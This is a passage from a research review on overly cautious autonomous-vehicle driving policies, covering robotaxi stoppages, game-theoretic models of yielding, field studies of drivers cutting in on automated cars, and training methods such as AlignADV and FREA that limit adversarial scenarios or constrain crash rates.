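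States have started to regulate the stoppages. From July 2026, a California law required operators to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. In October, Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reported a new penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

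A car that holds up an ambulance for five minutes stays well within California's 30-minute limit, even though the delay may matter more to the patient than a dent in a vehicle would.

### Harm that never reaches the crash report

A robotaxi that stops for no reason can contribute to a crash without being hit itself, for example when a driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist, or when cars collide at the back of the queue behind it, a few hundred metres away. Under the federal rules in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, companies were supposed to report incidents to which their car had contributed, even without contact. But the company first has to find out about the crash and connect it with its own car, which may have driven off by then.

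The reports also come from the companies. Jang used a language model to read their descriptions and decide which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that it was the automated vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang attributes this to the model following the operators' framing of events, and so uses the recorded contact points for the main analysis. There is no such independent record for checking the companies' accounts of who braked and why.

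The effects of delays are even harder to trace. Neither the crash files nor the city's account of the power cut includes what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. A few minutes' delay might make no difference or might be fatal, and collision counts wouldn't show which. The crashes that a cautious car prevents don't appear in any report either, and the only sign of them is the low overall crash rates.

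Waymo has given California's regulator some of the missing details about its stoppages, but SFMTA says the company claims they are confidential. As a result, city officials can't check how many of the 1,593 stops during the power cut were on the way to a fire station or hospital.

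## How do other road users treat a car that always yields?

If drivers and pedestrians learn that an automated car always gives way, they may stop giving way to it, which could then partly justify its caution. Game theory predicts this fairly clearly, but the evidence from real roads is mixed. Some studies have found that people accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars, while a US government experiment found no significant increase in cut-ins or tailgating.

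### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. *Self-concept in fairness and rule establishment during a competitive game* describes the usual payoffs. A driver who swerves alone loses something to the other, nobody gains or loses if both swerve, and both lose heavily if they crash. A contested merge works the same way if swerving means yielding. In this illustration, the automated car's score comes first:

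| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −100, −100 | 1, −1 |
| **Car yields** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes: the car goes and the other driver yields, or the reverse. In either one, changing course alone would make a player worse off. (There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random and go 1% of the time, so they crash in one encounter in 10,000.)

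The outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. A driver who knows that the car always yields scores 1 by going and 0 by yielding, so the driver goes every time and the car loses a point.

Suppose the car goes with probability $x$. The other driver scores $1 - 101x$ on average by going and $-x$ by yielding, so yielding is better once $x$ is above 1%. If a crash were a million times as bad as giving way, the threshold would be one in a million. Even a very small chance that the car will go can therefore make other drivers yield, as long as they believe the chance is real.

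Going first can make another driver yield only if that driver wants to avoid a crash. The risk of a collision can't deter an adversary rewarded for causing one, so a policy trained only against such adversaries has no chance to learn that others may yield when it goes first.

### Millard-Ball's pedestrians

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied game theory to people crossing in front of automated cars. His summary for urban planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), sets out most of the argument:

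1. A pedestrian and a driver both want to go first, but a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more.
2. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, even when they have right of way, because the driver may be drunk or not looking.
3. An automated car is never drunk or distracted, and it stops for people.
4. Pedestrians know this and can tell which cars are automated.
5. They therefore do better by crossing whenever the car has room to stop.

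In this model, pedestrians wait because human drivers are unreliable. How much pedestrians would change their behavior around a car that always yields would depend on local habits. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, pedestrians in Manhattan already often insist on their right of way, and drivers there expect it.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Millard-Ball's three possible futures. Pedestrians might take over city centres, governments might hold them back with fences and fines, or people might keep driving themselves because automated cars are too slow. In his summary for planners, he imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. He was more moderate in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), where he said some people would let the cars through and the cars would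 still be viable in cities, but slower.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball's own paper points out that people may not be able to pick out automated cars while they are still being introduced. Suppose human drivers fail to stop for one pedestrian in 1,000, automated cars always stop, and a pedestrian steps out only if the risk is below one in 10,000. If the cars all look alike, more than 90% of them have to be automated before the pedestrian steps out. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof is much easier to recognise, so this objection applies less to it.

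Stopping distance also limits how much pedestrians can exploit a car that always yields. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, even with no reaction time, so it will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead.

US law gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks, so a person who crosses there in front of an automated car may be using a right that human drivers had made too dangerous to use. The car loses time, but this isn't a failure of the traffic system. Traffic law could discourage people from stepping out elsewhere on the road, and the cars' cameras might make it easier to enforce.

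### Sequential chicken

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the single decision into a series, because a car and a pedestrian can both adjust their speed as they approach. Their model, sequential chicken, works as follows:

1. Divide each path into squares. The car is $y$ squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is $x$ squares away.
2. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares).
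3. Each turn costs both of them time. If they reach the crossing point together, both suffer a much larger crash penalty.
4. Work backwards from the end, solving a small game for each pair of positions.

The expected scores from a given position are

$$v_{y,x} = \text{value}\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the car's choices, slow then fast, and the columns are the pedestrian's. "Value" means the score each can expect if both play the equilibrium of that small game.

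If two cars are equally far from the point where their paths cross and both slow down, they are still on course to meet. Each therefore has to choose at random whether to yield, with a chance of yielding that rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one car yields and the other doesn't, the tie is broken and both can go fast. There is always some chance that neither yields in time.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, conclude that a car which always yields will make no progress through a series of encounters with other road users. A car that occasionally refuses to yield will get through, but on rare occasions it will collide with someone. They call deliberately provoking crashes unethical and look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often, such as sounding its horn at people who block the way, spraying them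 with water or coming uncomfortably close to them.

The model probably overstates the need for a collision risk, because neither player in it can stop completely. A real car can usually stop if it has enough room.

Whether constant yielding freezes a car also depends on how many people are crossing. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random, and the car lets all of them go first and needs a five-second gap between them. The waiting-time formula used earlier for merges gives an average wait of less than a second if someone arrives every 20 seconds, about four seconds if someone arrives every five seconds, and more than two minutes if someone arrives every second. A car that always yields could therefore drive through most of a city with little delay but still get stuck outside a stadium.

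How much of a threat a car would need to pose is hard to measure. Camara and Fox report that pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory behaved as if a collision was about as bad as losing three seconds, while people facing a simulated car in virtual reality treated a crash as almost infinitely bad.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, put the model on a small self-driving vehicle limited to 0.2 metres a second and asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of it. The participants had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to roughly the vehicle's speed. Their chance of yielding rose as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but in the best fit, avoiding a collision was again worth only three seconds.

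The pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters, but the experimenter moved the vehicle's start closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, so this figure doesn't show who would normally win. The experiment also had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, so it can't show that the threat helped the vehicle make progress.

Participants knew that a person on board would stop the vehicle if they were in danger. There were three emergency stops in 540 crossings, and the participants involved said they had deliberately tested this safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it. This suggests that a guaranteed stop tempts some people to exploit it, but not most, at least in a laboratory.

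### Do drivers take smaller gaps?

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test in the Netherlands that isolated the effect of believing that a car is automated. Eighteen people encountered the same test car with two different appearances, one of which included a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. A professional driver controlled the car in both cases and tried to drive the same way.

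In one study, participants waited beside the road as a car approached at 40 km/h, and each lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when they thought the car was automated. They also pulled in closer after overtaking it, and being told good things about automated cars led to closer interactions.

The gap result is based on a hand signal, though, and a participant who misjudged the gap was in no danger. The researchers also showed participants pictures of the two versions beforehand, so some may have guessed what the study was about.

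Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked at real traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. They compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 cases of one cutting in ahead of another human driver:

| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
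| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |

The difference is real but fairly small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one ahead of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time. The very smallest gaps were less common ahead of the Waymo, which doesn't fit a simple account of drivers bullying the car.

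The paper also says that drivers closed in on the Waymo at higher speeds. But it defines the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, and the median was positive. By that definition, the car cutting in was usually faster, so the gap was growing, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo's long following distance may create the space for these manoeuvres. Their data also don't show that people cut in on it more often, because the comparison group includes cut-ins ahead of every other tracked vehicle within 75 metres.

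A US government experiment found no significant difference in cut-ins or tailgating between a car with self-driving signs and the same car without them. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports on the drives, made in a Cadillac on Maryland freeways in 2019. When the car had the signs, passing drivers stared at it for longer, took longer to overtake it and more often moved out of the lane beside it.

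Following drivers were less likely to tailgate the marked car when it displayed "Automation ON" than when it displayed "Automation OFF". So they were reacting to the message as well as the car's odd appearance, and if anything the message made them more careful. But in 2019 few drivers in Maryland had seen a self-driving car, so they had little chance to learn that one would yield.

Results from driving simulators are also mixed. Soni and colleagues' review includes a German study in which 17 people were more likely to take a gap in front of an automated car when they were short of time. In a Dutch study of 51 people, drivers accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter at on-ramps when groups of automated cars had their own lane, but not when the cars were mixed into general traffic. Another study found no difference when an automated car was clearly recognisable.

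Average results may hide opposite reactions to automated cars. In a Chinese field test of ten drivers, those who trusted automated cars followed them closely, while sceptics stayed further back. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* found significant changes in the behaviour of more than 90% of its participants, but they didn't all change in the same way. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a dispute over whether drivers' reactions depend on how automated cars behave or on how much the drivers trust the technology.

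Surveys suggest more strongly that people will exploit automated cars. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020), people in China and South Korea reported a stronger intention to bully automated cars than cars driven by humans. Discover's *Volvo fears human drivers will bully driverless cars* describes a survey of 12,000 people in 11 European countries, in which more combative drivers seemed keener to share the road with self-driving cars. But people may not drive the way they say they would, especially when a mistake could wreck their own car.

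The tests with disguised cars measured reactions to a label. The cars didn't always yield, and people had little time to learn what they would do. A laboratory experiment outside traffic suggests that yielding affects how people treat a machine, separately from the fact that it is a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played a cooperation game and knew when their partner was an AI system. They cooperated with fair systems about as often as with other people, but less often with systems that almost always cooperated. Nobody risks a collision in the game, so the effect could be much weaker on a road.

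### When caution creates its own evidence

In the earlier merge example, entering a gap was the better choice as long as drivers closed fewer than 7.3% of gaps. Suppose they close 1% at first, but the car always waits. Other drivers learn that they can speed up without consequence, and the rate rises to 10%. Entering now scores −1 on average and waiting scores 2, so waiting has become the better choice.

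If engineers train the next policy on traffic recorded around a car that always yields, that policy will meet drivers who really do close gaps more often. The recordings won't show that the previous policy's yielding helped cause this behavior.

A single car also could not easily reverse the change. Drivers respond to what they expect from that kind of car, so one bold car would lose an average of 3 points per merge until its whole fleet had a new reputation. It would crash in a tenth of its merges. Edging forward at low speed would rebuild the reputation more safely.

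Cut-ins on a motorway are a much milder problem. Each one puts the car about one place further back in the traffic, which delays it by roughly two seconds, so 30 cut-ins would add about a minute to a journey. The feedback matters most at merges and crossings, where the car can't proceed until someone lets it in.

This mechanism is plausible, but the studies above don't establish it. They would need to show the same drivers learning from repeated encounters and then treating the cars worse.

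### Bolder robotaxis

Waymo updated its cars to drive less hesitantly after the San Francisco power cut. That change concerned dark traffic lights, so it gives little evidence on whether the cars should yield less to drivers who cut in.

Later complaints have included risky driving as well as hesitation. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its cars to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

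These reports show a danger in making a car more assertive to stop people exploiting it, because the person who seems to be taking advantage of the car may be a police officer closing the road. They don't show that more assertive software caused the incidents, since a car that drives past a roadblock may have failed to recognise it.

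## Which changes to training reduce timidity, and what do they cost?

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent timidity during training rather than correct it afterward. Some methods stop the adversary from creating unavoidable crashes, and others change the policy's reward. A method that fixes one cause of timidity may not fix another. In the merge example, the car could always avoid the crash by waiting, so removing unavoidable crashes from training would still leave it waiting at every gap.

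### Teaching the adversary to leave a way out

Ma and colleagues' cooperative bonus and Huang and colleagues' mixed objective both pay the adversary to hold back. AlignADV, the system that Mei and colleagues described in June 2026, instead retrains the network that invents the attacks:

1. A traffic-prediction network looks at one second of a recorded scene and proposes 32 paths that a nearby vehicle might take next.
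2. The simulator reruns the scene once for each path, with a rule-based expert driving the ego vehicle. The expert knows in advance where every other vehicle will go.
3. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of its route.
4. The researchers pair a solvable path with an unsolvable one from the same scene. If the expert fails on all 32, they prefer a path on which it gets further before failing. They skip scenes in which every path is solvable.
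5. They adjust the network to make the preferred path in each pair more likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a method first developed for language models. For a preferred path $w$ and a rejected path $l$, training reduces

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{G(w)}{G_0(w)} - \beta \log\frac{G(l)}{G_0(l)}\right)$$

$G$ is the probability that the adjusted network assigns to a path, and $G_0$ is the probability that the original network assigned to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the adjusted network stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred path becomes more probable and the rejected path becomes less probable.

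The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after.

The share of solvable paths rose from 96.05% to 99.87%, so only about 4% were unsolvable to begin with. These percentages imply about 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes. The unsolvable share was probably higher among the attacks that policies faced, because the system picks the path most likely to cause a collision. But the 606 unsolvable paths could have come from as few as 19 scenes or as many as 480, and the published counts don't show how many. If they came from only 19, they probably had little effect on how the policies drove.

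### Choosing what to practise

The full version of AlignADV also chooses which scenes the policy practises. A second network estimates the policy's chance of success, $\hat{p}$, in each stored scene, partly from what the policy would do in 149 standard traffic situations. The scene gets a weight of $1-\hat{p}$, so a scene with a 10% chance of success comes up nine times as often as one with a 90% chance.

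AlignADV's way of choosing scenes would give an impossible scene the highest weight, while the learnability measure $p(1-p)$ would give it none. AlignADV therefore depends on the earlier steps having removed impossible scenes.

Mei and colleagues tested the finished policies on 98 scenes:

| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completion, ordinary traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completion, under attack |
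|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| Unrestricted adversary | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks, random scenes | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by fixed difficulty | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted success | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

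In ordinary traffic, training on solvable attacks alone prevented about one more crash in 98 scenes than training against the unrestricted adversary. Choosing scenes by predicted success prevented about three more. The choice of scenes also changed route completion by nearly five points, while solvability changed it by two.

These tables don't include speed or headway, so they can't show that AlignADV reduced timidity. Policies trained against the unrestricted adversary may not have been very timid to begin with. If failed drives end halfway along the route on average, as the earlier correction assumed, these policies covered about 98% of the route in drives without a failure, compared with about 99% for policies trained with the full method.

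Training with the full method took 40.6% fewer steps than training against the unrestricted adversary to bring the ordinary crash rate below 16%, a saving of about 386,000 simulator steps. The comparison doesn't appear to count the preparation, which involves running the expert on 32 paths in each of the 382 training scenes and takes up to about a million steps. These steps need less computation than training steps because the expert isn't learning, and the adjusted network can be reused.

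### What the expert's verdict leaves out

Crashes under attack also fell with AlignADV, so its tests showed no loss of robustness. But which paths count as solvable depends on the expert used to judge them. AlignADV's expert has no rule for swerving, so a policy trained on the paths it can solve may get less practice at escapes that need steering.

The expert's foresight can cause the opposite problem, where the filter keeps some scenarios that teach timidity. The expert can brake before an attack is visible, so the filter may keep a scene that a driver without foresight could survive only by having already slowed down. A policy that meets many such scenes may learn to slow down for every vehicle that might attack.

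The 85% rule also discourages scenes where the right response is to stop and wait. That could make the policy bolder, but it gives the policy less practice at justified caution.

Training on unavoidable crashes can also be useful if the reward takes account of impact speed, because the policy can learn from them to slow down before impact. Braking from 15 to 8 metres a second removes about 72% of a car's kinetic energy. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the single expert with several more capable ones, which would help with swerving but not with the last two problems.

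### Restraining each attack

An older method makes the adversary check, as it drives, whether the ego vehicle still has a way out. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate this for each state $s$ with

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t)$$

Here $h$ is −1 if every other vehicle is beyond a set distance and a positive number if one is closer. The maximum gives the worst moment of the drive, and the minimum finds the policy $\pi$ whose worst moment is least bad. If $V$ is negative, some way of driving keeps every other vehicle beyond that distance. The researchers trained a network to estimate $V$ from simulated drives by several driving programs, some of them unsafe.

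As long as the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision, the adversary earns reward for heading towards a point where their paths could conflict. When the ego vehicle can no longer avoid one, training pushes the adversary to make avoidance possible again.

At simulated junctions in one CARLA town, the same driving program crashed in 37.5% of runs against an unrestricted adversary and 5.0% against FREA. Chen and colleagues also tested an adversary that lost a fixed number of points whenever the car no longer had a way to escape, and the crash rate against it was 11.25%. In a second town, the crash rates were 30.0% against the unrestricted adversary, 24.3% against the one with the fixed penalty, and 5.7% against FREA. The penalty reduced crashes much less in the second town, so a fixed penalty can evidently be too small to outweigh the points an adversary gains from a good attack.

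Under FREA's definition, the car has a way out only if it can stay beyond the set distance, not just avoid a crash. This may explain why the measured rate of having no way out fell only from 36% to 31% in the first town while crashes fell by 87%. A larger distance would make the adversary gentler and give the policy less practice with attacks it could survive. The estimates also varied with the training settings, which Chen and colleagues attribute to too little recorded data.

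The FREA paper uses its attacks only to test driving programs, so its results can't show whether training against them reduces timidity. The attacks did slow one program, which took 55 seconds per run in ordinary traffic and 67 seconds against a FREA adversary trained against that program. In one published example, a vehicle cuts across the car's right turn, the car stops and waits, and the simulator then picks another vehicle to attack it. A policy trained in such traffic could learn to keep waiting. FREA partly guards against this by ending an attack that obstructs traffic or goes on too long.

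### How much hostile traffic is too much?

To stop the car in the merge example from always waiting, its training has to include drivers who let it in.

Suppose the adversary closes every gap and appears in some share of the training drives, while ordinary drivers, who close 1% of gaps, appear in the rest. If the car can't tell which kind of driver it faces, its best policy is to enter gaps only if the adversary appears in fewer than about 6.3% of drives. A 5% share would therefore stop the car from being timid, but it would crash every time it met the adversary.

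A car doesn't have to give up safety around hostile drivers to be less timid around ordinary ones if it trained with both and can tell them apart by edging forward and observing how they respond.

AlignADV uses hostile traffic much more often than the example allows. The chance that it generates a new attack for a training drive starts at zero and reaches 90% halfway through training. Its policies still covered most of their routes, perhaps because the attacks were easier to recognise or get past than a driver who closes every gap.

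### Learning from near misses

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the shortage of dangerous events. One response is to train on near misses as well as crashes. If near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes, the policy in the first section that crashed once in 10,000 drives would have a near miss about once every ten drives.

Henry Liu, who led the Michigan project, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training fixes one fault and another side of the problem appears later. Timidity could be one of these side effects. University of Michigan Engineering's account gives no speeds or journey times, so it is unclear whether the car also became slower when its safety performance improved by 90%.

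Mei and colleagues cite the *Nature Communications* paper by Feng, Zhu and colleagues for the claim that unsolvable scenarios make policies conservative and less efficient in normal traffic. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that adding near misses restores the lost progress. Feng's team has published its training code in *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), so other researchers could add the missing measurements.

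Near misses can make a car bolder or more timid, depending on how the reward function scores them. The car can learn to copy a successful escape, but the reward function may instead penalise every close pass. Suppose the car in the merge example can enter safely with a margin of 1.5 seconds, which scores 10, while waiting scores 2. If the designers deduct 9 points for any margin below two seconds, entering scores 1, so the car waits even though no other driver is hostile.

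*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) adds near misses to Pinto and colleagues' two-player training. The rewards still provide a learning signal in scenarios that end in a collision, and the adversary gradually becomes more aggressive. The paper reports significantly better driving. An adversary that aims for near misses may give the policy less practice with attacks that would cause a collision, so a fair test would include an adversary that tries to hit the policy's car.

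### Paying for progress and charging for braking

The most direct remedy for timidity is to reward progress or penalise delay. How strong the penalty needs to be depends on how often the discount factor is applied, which is easy to overlook. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) applies a factor of 0.99 every eighth of a second, or about 0.92 per second, whereas the earlier merge calculation applied 0.99 once a second.

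Suppose a car loses $c$ points for each second it waits and 100 points for a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, waiting forever loses $100c$ points if each step lasts one second, but only $12.5c$ if each step lasts an eighth of a second. Waiting forever is then worse than crashing only if $c$ exceeds 8, instead of 1. Shortening the time step without changing the discount factor therefore makes waiting more attractive. Too large a waiting penalty still makes the car force its way into traffic.

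Penalising needless braking is harder, because the car has to brake before it knows whether the danger is real. Suppose hitting a child loses 1,000 points and each hard brake loses $b$ points. If a shape behind a van has probability $p$ of being a child, the car does best to brake when $1000p > b$. In the earlier example, one hard brake in 1,000 was for a real child, so the car brakes if $b$ is 0.5 and drives on if $b$ is 2. The larger penalty removes all 1,000 hard brakes, including the one that saves the child.

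Penalising the car only when braking turns out to have been unnecessary hardly helps. If that is true 999 times out of 1,000, the average penalty is almost the same as if all braking were penalised. The penalty reduces timidity without also discouraging necessary braking only if the car could have known at the time that it didn't need to brake, for example because the other vehicle had already stopped to let it through.

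*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compares two goals under the same safety rule. The software predicts where other vehicles will go and uses those predictions to rule out unsafe actions. Within those limits, one network learned to keep as far as possible from other vehicles, and another learned to minimise braking.

Rewarding distance made the distance-keeping network somewhat hesitant, mostly in sparse traffic, where it often paused briefly after the way was clear. In dense traffic, it was more likely to go as soon as it could. The pauses are timid only if they don't reduce risk, and distance alone isn't enough to tell whether they do. The braking network kept slightly more distance than random choices among the permitted actions, but the effect was much smaller than for the distance-keeping network.

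The same experiments showed that designers can't keep raising a penalty until the car drives as intended, because larger penalties cause larger updates to the network, which can disrupt learning.

### Limiting crashes instead of pricing them

With a fixed crash penalty, the designers choose the price of a crash, and the crash rate follows from it. They can instead choose the crash rate and let training find the price:

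$$\max_\theta\ J_{\text{progress}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{crash}}(\theta) \le \delta$$

A common method subtracts $\lambda P_{\text{crash}}$ from the progress score and keeps adjusting the price $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(P_{\text{crash}} - \delta)\right)$$

$\delta$ is the highest permitted crash rate, and $\eta$ sets how fast the crash penalty changes. The penalty rises while the car's crash rate is above $\delta$ and falls once it is below.

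With ordinary drivers, 1% of gaps in the merge example close. Merging scores 10, waiting scores 2, and a crash scores 0 before any penalty. With a fixed penalty of 789 points per crash, the car enters every gap, but at 791 it enters none. With a limit of one crash per 200 gaps instead, the best permitted policy enters half of them, and a slightly stricter limit makes it enter slightly fewer. A crash limit therefore lets designers adjust the car's caution gradually without having to find the 790-point threshold.

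Limiting the crash rate doesn't cure timidity if training measures that rate against the adversary. If the adversary closes every gap and causes a crash each time, a car allowed to crash in one of every 200 merges can enter only one gap in 200. Designers need one limit for ordinary traffic and a looser one for adversarial traffic. Loosening the adversarial limit further makes the car less robust.

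A limit on the average crash rate can also allow frequent crashes in one type of situation. If 5% of drives involve a merge, a car that crashes in 10% of those drives and in no others stays within an overall limit of 0.5%.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* compares its own method with this kind of adjustable penalty. Another method in the comparison ranks the car's possible actions by their learned value as it drives and takes the best one that passes a safety test. If the test is too strict, stopping may be the only action that passes, as happened with the reactive robot in the cafeteria. A runtime check can therefore freeze a car even if training has made its policy less timid.

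There is little evidence on how crash limits affect timidity. According to the editorial *Applications of Machine Learning in Automotive Engineering*, Zhao and colleagues found that constraints made highway driving safer and more stable than unconstrained learning did, but the editorial's summary doesn't mention speed. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA* observes that most studies of this kind judge policies by success rate, reward, collisions or whether they satisfy the constraint. Fan and colleagues trained a car to turn left with a limit on collision risk, and it was only about 4% slower than the fastest method in their comparison, so a limit doesn't have to slow the car much.

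### Comparing remedies at equal robustness

A change to training can make a policy less timid just by making it less robust to worst-case traffic. To find out whether the change does anything more, researchers have to compare policies that are equally robust.

A method can look more timid than another only because its policy is more robust. Suppose method A's policy crashes in 10% of drives against new adversaries and loses 12 seconds per journey in ordinary traffic, while method B's policy crashes in 7% and loses 15 seconds. The researchers then raise the crash penalty in method A until its policy also crashes in 7% of drives, and it now loses 21 seconds per journey. Method B is therefore less timid at equal robustness.

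A comparison of this kind has four steps:

1. Train each method at several levels of caution and from several random starts. The researchers can vary the crash penalty, the crash limit or, for ADV-0, the temperature. Each method gets the same amount of simulation, including any preparation.
2. Freeze each policy and train several new adversaries against it. All the adversaries have the same powers and training time, are rewarded only for collisions, and have to leave a way out.
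3. Select the settings at which the methods have equal crash rates against these adversaries.
4. Drive the selected policies on the same routes in ordinary, reactive traffic, and compare their delays, refused gaps, headways and needless braking.

Using several adversaries matters because the one trained against a policy doesn't always cause the most crashes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the driving program PlanT crashed in 61% of runs with an unrestricted adversary trained against another program, but in only 45% with one trained against PlanT itself. Researchers should therefore report the crash rate for the most damaging adversary as well as the average. They need about 2,200 independent drives per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between crash rates of 5% and 7%.

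It is also useful to compare an adversarially trained policy with a conventionally trained one that has a longer headway and a lower top speed. If the adversarially trained policy makes no more progress at the same crash rate, adversarial training may have only made it more cautious. Good training should be able to do better than this baseline. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, the learned policies performed much better than a simple rule that increased the safety margin.

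Human drivers can show what normal progress looks like. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* reports the average for ten people who drove in a virtual-reality simulator under the same conditions as its policies. The range would be useful too, because a car slower than the average driver may still be within the normal range.

The traffic in the last step should include merges, where timidity can do the most damage. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020) includes a suitable merge, in which the ego vehicle must cut in between two cars and the rear car can accelerate to block it. Researchers could run that merge with a hostile driver in the rear car to test robustness and with an ordinary driver to test progress.

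In Mei and colleagues' results, two groups of policies had similar crash rates under attack. Those trained against the unrestricted adversary crashed in 35.77% of scenes, and those trained on solvable attacks chosen by fixed difficulty crashed in 35.50%. In ordinary traffic, the first group covered 75.73% of the route and the second 74.47%, so solvable attacks brought no extra progress at about equal robustness. However, the difference in progress is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the two groups practised different selections of scenes. The paper doesn't report training new adversaries against the finished policies, which might have shown a larger gap between their crash rates.
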